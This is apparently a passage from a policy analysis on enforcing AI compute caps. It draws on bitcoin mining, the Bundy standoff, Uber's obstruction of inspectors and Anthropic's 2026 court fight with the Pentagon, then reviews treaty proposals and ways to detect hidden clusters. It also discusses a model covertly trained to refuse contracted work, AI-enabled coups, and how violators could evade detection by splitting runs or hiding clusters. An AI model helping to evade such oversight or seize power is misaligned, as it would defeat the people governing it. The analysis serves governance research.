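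China's share is far below its 46 per cent in April 2021, but the amount of mining there may be larger. Cambridge's figures imply a world total of about 150 EH/s in early 2021. If that was also the total in April, China had roughly 70 EH/s, half of Luxor's estimate for China in late 2025. The two organisations' estimates may not be fully comparable. Newer machines also need much less electricity per guess, so Chinese miners may not be using more power than before.

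The Chinese government almost certainly had enough force to act against the miners. It has a large police force and state-owned power companies, and most of the miners were within its borders, so its reach in the deterrence model used earlier was close to 1. But it had trouble finding them, because they spread their machines over many small sites and sometimes used electricity from outside the public grid. Local officials with surplus power to sell may also have been reluctant to look.

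China's mining ban succeeded if its purpose was to stop mining from being a large, open industry there. But it left an eighth of the world's mining in place, so it would be a poor model for a compute cap meant to prevent even one dangerous training run.

### How AI training compares

AI training resembles bitcoin mining in some ways that matter for relocation, but it is harder to spread across many sites and depends more on a few suppliers.

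| | Offshore radio | Bitcoin mining | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hardware | A ship can sail away | Machines travel as ordinary freight | Servers travel as freight but may need export licences |
| Links between machines | None needed | Very slow links are enough | Large runs need very fast links |
| Power | Tens of kilowatts | Any amount, split among many sites | About 14 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, usually at one site |
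| Dependence on others | Advertisers, food and fuel | Machine makers and cheap power | A few chip companies, large power supplies and usually investors |
| Operators | About ten stations | Thousands | Probably a few dozen able to do the largest runs |

Weight would not stop an AI developer from moving. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers of about 130 kg each, or roughly 160 tonnes, which two large cargo aircraft could carry. Smugglers have already moved servers across several borders.

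The links between machines make a bigger difference. A mining machine needs only a little data to start guessing and sends back very little, so it works equally well alone or beside a thousand others. Chips training one AI model have to keep exchanging results. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the machines must exchange two bytes for each parameter after every step, they exchange 200 gigabytes per step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Each exchange would take 4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link of the kind used in AI clusters, 27 minutes over a 1-gigabit internet connection, and almost five months over HavenCo's satellite link.

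Better methods could reduce this difference. DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, matched ordinary training in a small experiment with 500 times less communication. If it worked as well for the larger model, the 1-gigabit connection would need only about 3 seconds per step on average. Developers could then divide a run among several smaller sites, though each site would still need many chips. Running a finished model is already more like mining, because separate copies can work without exchanging anything.

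Chinese miners show how much computing people can hide if they can divide it up. China's recorded 21 per cent share of bitcoin mining in January 2022 was about 40 million trillion guesses per second (40 EH/s). An Antminer S19, a leading machine at the time, made 95 trillion guesses per second and used 3.25 kilowatts. Reaching China's total would take about 420,000 of these machines and 1.4 gigawatts, roughly a hundred times the power of ten thousand H100s. An AI cluster that used even a tenth as much power in one place would be easier for a regulator to find.

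AI developers are also more exposed to a supply cut-off than bitcoin miners were, even though a few companies dominate the market for mining machines as well. The largest, Bitmain, is Chinese. It stopped shipping machines to mainland China in October 2021 but kept selling them abroad, so the ban did not stop miners from buying machines in other countries. By contrast, existing American export rules restrict advanced chips in many of the places where an AI developer might want to go.

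The British ban worked because offshore stations needed advertisers on land. AI fits this comparison less closely, because although a developer that sells to the public needs customers, one funded by investors or a government can train a model for months without selling anything. Bitcoin miners are even harder to cut off from income, because the network pays them in bitcoins and they need no advertisers or customers.

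Enforcement should be easier against large AI developers because there are few of them. Britain had about ten stations to close and knew who owned most of them, while China had to find thousands of miners. But a single AI developer that ignores a cap could defeat it, which is not true of a single miner who ignores a ban.

Old mining sites could help AI developers relocate faster. CoinGeek describes mining companies switching to AI data centres, which cost much more to build but earn more per megawatt. A mining site already has a large power supply, though it usually needs better cooling and networks before developers can train AI models there. Kazakhstan could offer such sites to a developer fleeing a compute cap, but the developer would probably need an American licence to take its chips there.

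## Refusal inside the regulator's territory: Nevada ranchers, Uber and Anthropic

A developer can stay in the country and still refuse to obey. In Nevada, supporters of the rancher Cliven Bundy brought guns. Uber, the ride-hailing company, obstructed inspectors in several countries, and the AI developer Anthropic took the US government to court.

### The standoff at Bunkerville

Bundy grazed cattle on federal land near Bunkerville, north-east of Las Vegas. In 1993 the Bureau of Land Management, which runs most federal rangeland, restricted grazing there to protect the desert tortoise. Bundy stopped paying his fees and denied that the federal government had any authority over the land. The bureau cancelled his permit, and federal courts ordered him to remove the cattle in 1998 and again in 2013. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that, by the bureau's count, he owed more than $1 million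 in fees and penalties by 2014. KNPR (2024) puts the fees at just under $1 million.

The bureau began rounding up the herd in April 2014. On 12 April, hundreds of militia members and protesters, some aiming rifles from a highway bridge, faced federal agents and local police for about an hour (KUNR, 2022). Witnesses later said they had feared that a car backfiring would start a massacre, but nobody fired. The agents left, and some 380 impounded cattle were released.

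Prosecutors waited almost two years before charging Bundy and 18 others. He then spent two years in jail, until a judge declared a mistrial in December 2017. A month later she dismissed the charges for good because prosecutors had withheld evidence, including assessments that the family was unlikely to be violent. One of his supporters was sentenced to 68 years, but Bundy, who owed the money, was never convicted over the standoff.

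The cattle were still on the land ten years later. E&E News' *A decade after Bunkerville standoff, Bundy cattle roam free* estimates that Bundy had 500 mother cows on a million acres, and his son Ryan told the Los Angeles Times that the bureau no longer contacted the family. In March 2024 the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, sued to force the government to remove the herd (Connecticut Public, 2024). There is no public sign that anyone has removed it since.

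The government failed to collect one man's fees and also lost control of the surrounding area, Gold Butte. Texas Public Radio's *Dispute Over Cattle Grazing Disrupts Patrols Of Federal Land* (2016) describes the area as unmanaged and unpatrolled since the standoff. After someone fired shots near a contract survey crew in 2015, field research there stopped. For a time, nobody enforced the rules against vandalism or off-road driving either, though most visitors did not object to those rules.

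### Why the agents left

The United States could have removed Bundy's cattle by sending more agents the next day or asking for soldiers. It was unwilling to, and the bureau's director, Neil Kornze, said the reason was the safety of employees and the public.

American officials had learned that caution from two earlier sieges. In 1992, at Ruby Ridge in Idaho, federal officers tried to arrest a man on a weapons charge, and a deputy marshal, the man's 14-year-old son and his wife died. The following year, four federal agents and about 80 members of a religious sect died at Waco, Texas. Most of the sect members who died were killed in a fire that ended the 51-day siege. Timothy McVeigh chose the second anniversary of that fire to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. When an armed group called the Freemen holed up on a Montana farm in 1996, the FBI waited 81 days, and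 they surrendered without a shot being fired.

The stakes at Bunkerville were also small. At the time, American transport officials valued preventing one death at about $9 million when they weighed the costs of safety rules. By that measure, an 11 per cent chance of killing one person would have had an expected cost equal to Bundy's debt. The true risk was surely higher, and more than one person could have died. Enforcing the court orders would also have shown that they count, but the value of showing this would have to be very large to justify a gunfight over grazing fees.

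Bundy's case suggests splitting "reach" in the deterrence model into the chance that the regulator is able to act and the chance that it chooses to. In Nevada the first was close to 1, but the second was low. An armed developer could expect the regulator to be more likely to choose to act if the developer's work were more dangerous. If officials believed that a training run could kill a great many people, an 11 per cent chance of a death in the raid would not deter them.

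Waiting can work when the defiant person has to move about. In January 2016, Bundy's sons Ammon and Ryan led an armed occupation of a wildlife refuge in Oregon. The authorities let people come and go for over three weeks, then stopped the leaders on a road away from the refuge. State police shot and killed one of them, LaVoy Finicum, and the last occupiers surrendered two weeks later. A jury acquitted the Bundy brothers that autumn. The government regained the refuge in 41 days, but it has waited decades to remove their father's cattle. A regulator could use waiting to stop a forbidden training run only if the wait ended before the run finished.

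### Whether other ranchers stopped paying

There is no good evidence on whether many other ranchers stopped paying grazing fees after the 2014 standoff, as would be expected if one armed holdout could undermine the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the extent of unauthorised grazing was largely unknown, because officials settled most cases informally and kept no record of them. Its count of nearly 1,500 formal cases covered 2010 to 2014, so it could hardly show a change after the standoff.

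A few ranchers did follow Bundy. Finicum, who had been at Bunkerville, stopped paying for his grazing in Arizona in 2015. But the bureau has about 18,000 grazing permits and leases, so a general refusal to pay would have been easy to notice.

Most ranchers had a good reason to keep paying, whatever they thought of Bundy. The federal fee in 2014 was $1.35 a month for a cow and her calf, far below the usual price of private pasture, and a permit adds to the value of a ranch. A rancher who copied Bundy would have risked that permit to save a small fee, with no assurance that hundreds of armed strangers would turn up a second time. AI developers would lose far more by obeying a compute cap, so Bundy's failure to start a movement is only weak evidence that they would comply.

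### Uber and the inspectors

Uber expanded in the early 2010s by opening in cities before resolving disputes over licences. Inspectors tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber, in the United States and several other countries, had been identifying users who were likely to be officials and showing them a misleading version of its app so that they could not get a car. Uber defended the program as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including competitors and people who wanted to attack drivers. Within days, it said it would stop using the program against regulators.

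Uber also cut local offices off from its central data when the authorities came to search them. Leaked documents that the Guardian and other newspapers published in 2022 recorded at least 12 such occasions in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Hungary, Romania and India. Uber said it had not used such methods since 2017. A spokeswoman for its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said he had never authorised anything that would obstruct justice, and that the tools protected customers' privacy and the company's intellectual property.

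The authorities mostly won something, but nowhere did they drive Uber out for good over its obstruction:

| Place | What the authorities did | What happened to Uber |
|---|---|---|
| France | Police detained two managers in June 2015, and a court fined the company €800,000 a year later, half of it suspended | It closed its service with unlicensed drivers within days of the arrests and kept its licensed one |
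| Quebec | A judge upheld tax searches in 2016 and found signs of an attempt to obstruct justice | The province legalised its service through a pilot scheme that year |
| Portland, Oregon | The city confirmed in 2017 that Uber had evaded its inspectors in 2014 | It kept operating, having been legal there since 2015 |
| London | The transport authority refused to renew its licence in 2017 and again in 2019 | It drove on during its appeals, and courts granted it new licences after it changed its management and practices |

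In France, two arrests achieved in four days what months of fines and raids had not. This fits the research on deterrence, since the managers lived where the police could find them and faced the consequences personally. The threat to Uber's London licence worked more slowly but probably changed more, because the company had to convince a court that it had become trustworthy and then keep convincing it to get the next renewal.

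Uber's best defence was its popularity. More than 850,000 people signed a petition against London's 2017 decision. When New York's mayor proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company changed its app to show customers the long waits it said they would face. The city dropped the plan, though it imposed a limit in 2018. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring drivers to be fingerprinted, and Uber and its rival Lyft left the city. Both returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overruled Austin.

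An AI developer could obstruct inspectors in similar ways. Its records, like Uber's, would be on servers that its staff could cut off access to from another country, so an inspector who arrived at an office with a warrant might find blank screens. The inspectors investigating Uber had other evidence because its cars were on public streets. For a data centre, the regulator would need records that the developer does not control, such as the power company's meter readings or the chip seller's invoices. It would also need a penalty for obstruction that does not depend on proving what the developer hid.

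### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best example so far of an AI company openly refusing a demand from its own government. The dispute was about contract terms and did not involve a compute cap or any other limit on training. Unlike a developer resisting a cap, Anthropic wanted more restrictions on its AI than the government did.

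The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

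On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

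Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Amodei wrote that military decisions were the department's to make, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The company says the government then punished it for speaking publicly.

The government objected to a supplier having any say at all. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said the company had suggested that officials call it for permission if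 they needed an exception. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a simpler argument he made in November, that the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, who cannot rely on a product whose terms forbid weapons development.

In a negotiation, a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, and an army can reasonably refuse to buy one with conditions attached. It was less clear whether the government could do more than buy from another supplier.

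### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later. On 27 August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made her order permanent and refused even a short delay. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

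Anthropic lost in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

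The two courts disagreed mainly about how much a developer controls a model it has handed over. Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that once the department has Claude, Anthropic cannot see the department's requests, change the model or switch it off. The usage policy was only a promise in a contract. The majority in Washington considered what Anthropic could do before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it could train a future version to refuse tasks the contract allows.

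That fear has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the military version had fewer restrictions, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Those tests would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military work. A refusal designed to appear only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find, though the court's record contains no evidence that Anthropic planned one.

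As of December 2026, the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work, while other federal agencies can use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

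### How hard the government could hit

The direct contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told Judge Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, so most of the potential loss depended on how other companies responded. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.

Taken literally, Hegseth's original announcement would have made Amazon and Google choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because both sell services to the military. They also provide much of the computing power Anthropic needs to train and run its models, so losing them could have done more damage than losing sales. Such a loss would have been a domestic version of the cut-off that stopped ZTE. The formal designation a few days later was much narrower, and Judge Lin held that no law allowed the wider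 boycott.

The measures did not ruin the company. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, and the shares closed the first day 17 per cent higher. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No one can say how the company would have fared if Judge Lin had not intervened so soon.

The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In the spring, while government lawyers were calling the company a security risk, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

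A less famous episode from the same year is closer to regulation. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on the grounds that users might get around their safeguards. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* says the two sides agreed on guardrails a few weeks later and the administration lifted the controls. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon in two courts, but it negotiated when the government restricted sales of its products. It had much more revenue at stake, and agreeing to stronger safeguards was probably easier than removing them.

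### What a developer could resist with

Going to court is the obvious way for a developer to resist, and it is quick. Even a developer that eventually loses can gain time. Judge Lin's temporary order lasted five months before her final ruling. On the earlier assumptions, ten thousand H100s running for that long would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold. A court that suspended a compute cap while it considered a challenge might therefore let the developer finish the forbidden run. However, Anthropic won because officials had acted with little legal basis and had said on social media that they were angry with it. A developer would have much weaker grounds for challenging a cap that Congress had passed and officials applied properly.

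Political allies can help a developer in court and outside it. In Washington, Anthropic had support from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and used the company's warnings about AI against it (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Many of Anthropic's allies were defending free speech and fair procedure, and some would presumably oppose a developer that defied a safety law. Developers can get more reliable support by spending money on politics. In 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry, including OpenAI's president, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict state regulation.

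Customers are less dependable allies than Uber's experience suggests. Uber's riders could complain to their mayor at no risk to themselves, but Anthropic's business customers had their own contracts to protect. At least one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with another federal agency. A developer is best protected when the government itself is a customer and would need years to replace it. Trump's order allowed six months, which suggests that officials thought they could manage without Claude, but not immediately.

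Technical control depends on where the AI runs. Anthropic could not switch off the copies it had delivered to the military, but a developer that serves a model from its own data centres can cut off any customer in seconds. Elon Musk had this kind of power over Ukraine's military in 2022, when he refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had no substitute, so it had to accept his decision. The United States has more options, including the Defense Production Act, which makes wilful refusal a crime. The maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, but the people who would face it live in the country.

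### Whether a developer could withstand a state

Some writers believe that a leading developer could eventually do more than delay a government. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that the largest technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital world, because they set its rules and governments cannot easily do so instead. He and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, extended the argument to AI developers in 2023.

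*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace the many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, whose cooperation has so far been needed to seize or resist state power. Those people could refuse, but a few executives with sole access to the best systems might have the equivalent of a huge, obedient staff for cyber-attacks, strategy and weapons design. Davidson and his co-authors think a head of state could use AI in the same way, so their argument does not always favour the company.

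Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied to Bremmer in 2021 that companies still do not control territory, command armies, tax or imprison people, or inspire as much loyalty as states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take a leading role in building the most powerful AI before the end of the decade, because it would never leave such a weapon to a start-up. Amodei's January 2026 essay falls between the two sides. He lists AI companies among those who might abuse the technology to gain power, but notes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

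The cases so far support Walt's view. Anthropic held out against one department because another branch of the same state protected it, so its case does not show that a company can withstand the state as a whole. American police can reach its offices, staff, suppliers and most of its computing power.

Davidson and his co-authors are writing about systems more capable than today's, so these cases cannot refute their argument, which depends on a developer being well ahead of everyone else, including the government. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. He would not have said that to a developer whose nearest rival was two years behind. A government that wants to keep its power over developers therefore has reason to make sure it can always buy from more than one.

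## Finding hidden clusters under a global compute cap

Bundy, Uber and Anthropic all resisted authorities who knew where to find them. A global compute cap would also have to stop developers, and perhaps governments, from training forbidden models on hidden clusters, which are groups of linked AI chips that the regulator does not know about. These clusters are harder to find when a forbidden training run needs fewer chips, so a lower cap is harder to enforce.

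### Where the proposals would set the cap

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first check that the developer was using only approved methods. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to register it and keep it in a monitored building.

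MIRI's cap is low, at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

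*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP. According to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the cap is a thousand times higher in both *A Narrow Path* (2025), which Miotti wrote with several co-authors, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling. The comparison classes this as a ban, but according to the paper, crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like the EU's threshold.

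| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Largest cluster allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No limit |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No fixed limit, but registration above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (unclear whether a ban) | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 10,000 H100s |
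| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100,000 H100s |

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre state their cluster limits in operations per second, converted here to H100s at 10^15 per chip. The caps span a thousandfold range because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system.

### How many chips a violator needs

On the assumptions used earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. A cluster working without a break would need these times to reach each cap:

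| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A violator would need about 80,000 H100s to exceed the highest cap within a year, but only about 80, which fit in ten servers, to exceed MIRI's.

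MIRI's registration limit of 16 chips is meant to leave a violator with too little computing power to finish a training run in a useful time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. Their figure is lower because they assume slightly better use of the chips and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Even two years is a long time to run a secret project on aging hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals, but MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

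### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a cap into three tasks. Inspectors must stop the owners of registered chips from breaking the rules, register every new chip, and find the unregistered chips that people already own.

Inspectors of registered chips would have access to the building, cameras that owners cannot tamper with, and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the work an owner had declared and compare the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, they would cut the power.

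The owner could also keep a log of what every chip did. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors would check enough of the log to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on an H100. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner would have to account for about 90 per cent of them. But a violator could spread the run over a year, so the owner would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

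It may be simpler for inspectors to limit the speed of the network links between groups of chips. Large training runs depend on fast links, so owners could still run existing models but not train large new ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to work however low the cap is, because inspectors can always shut a building down as a last resort. This assumes the host government lets them. The paper covers only technical feasibility, and legal and political obstacles may well cause trouble sooner than technical ones.

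### Registering new chips

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. The supply chain depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that leading AI chips need. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered building. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

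Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would also have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips, which it has spent years protecting from American pressure.

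Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. It would be easier to build if older, simpler chips were enough for a forbidden run, but it would still be larger and more visible than the clusters it supplied.

### Searching for the chips already sold

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's total, so it does not shrink as manufacturers produce more and better chips. If the world's stock grew from 20 million chips to 100 million, a million hidden chips would fall from 5 per cent of the total to 1 per cent, but their owners could still train the same models.

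Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has done the best public search for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government that also searched for smaller ones would find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but an inspector who knows the owner would still have to find the building.

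That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, a million chips could fill a hundred clusters of 10,000, and each cluster could reach MIRI's cap in three days. Most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary server rooms, but enforcing a treaty would require confirming that.

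Satellites can find large clusters by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts (14 with the larger cooling allowance used earlier). A cluster that size needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

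A program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images had similar results. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they cannot rule out that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice if its owner were actively hiding it.

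Electricity records help because a data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night, unlike most offices. But paper mills, aluminium smelters and bitcoin mines also use power steadily, and American officials have identified 137 large bitcoin mines in the United States alone. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to all aluminium smelters to check that none had been turned into a data centre. A cluster of 100 H100s uses only about 100 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses, and a cluster with its own generator may not appear in a power company's records.

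These methods might be enough to enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, at least for now, since a violator would need a very large site to exceed it within a year. They are not nearly enough for MIRI's cap, because a cluster of 80 H100s is more than a hundred times smaller than the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find.

### Better algorithms and scattered sites

Finding clusters also gets harder as algorithms improve. If the number of chips needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from N chips to n is:

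years = log(N ÷ n) ÷ log(r)

The table starts with a system that needs 10,000 chips today. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, based on a 2024 study of past progress. The future rate is uncertain, so the table also shows the results if progress were twice as fast.

| Chips needed | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
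| 1,000 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 5.9 years | 3.6 years |

Within about one to two years, a violator could move from a site that satellites can probably find to one that they probably can't. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

If the threefold rate has continued since MIRI published its draft in November 2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP now produces about what 3 × 10^24 FLOP did then. At that rate, regulators who wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to reduce the 16-chip limit to a single H100 within two and a half years. An H100 has only 3 to 10 times the computing power of most consumer PCs, so regulators would have to start monitoring home computers a year or two later. A higher cap would give them more time only if dangerous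 systems need that much compute. Even then, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years.

All the proposals include a way to lower the cap. Miotti's treaty would require a review at least once a year, while MIRI's would let the head of its technical body change the cap immediately for 30 days in an emergency. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches an earlier model's test results with less compute. These procedures would keep the official cap up to date, but after each reduction, enforcers would have to find smaller clusters too.

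Scher and Thiergart expect violators to split runs among several sites if large training runs become illegal, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. This is one of their main reasons for tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings, since several ordinary buildings would be harder to spot than one large one.

### Records, witnesses and inspections

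Governments would have better information about chips in their own countries than satellite images provide. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers and comparing them with the clusters that owners register. Someone who bought 5,000 chips and registered 3,000 would have to explain the difference.

However, sales records are reliable only if the buyer is honest. In the Supermicro case, they would have listed servers as being in Southeast Asia when those servers had allegedly gone to China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With a range that wide, inspectors would not know how many chips to look for. Financial records could help if a supposed owner had no money of its own, as with Hao Global in Houston.

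Governments could also pay owners of hidden chips to come forward. Under MIRI's plan, they could buy the chips, including broken ones that someone might repair, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to a monitored building. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying a million H100s would cost about $31 billion. These offers would attract owners who wanted money, but not a developer or government that wanted a forbidden model.

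Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden cluster. MIRI's proposed treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues think people inside a secret project might report it because they themselves fear superintelligence.

Small projects have fewer people who could report them. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. If five people know, it is only about 10 per cent. A government could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching their families. Interviews with electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers would reach people outside this group, some of whom might not know they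 had worked on anything secret.

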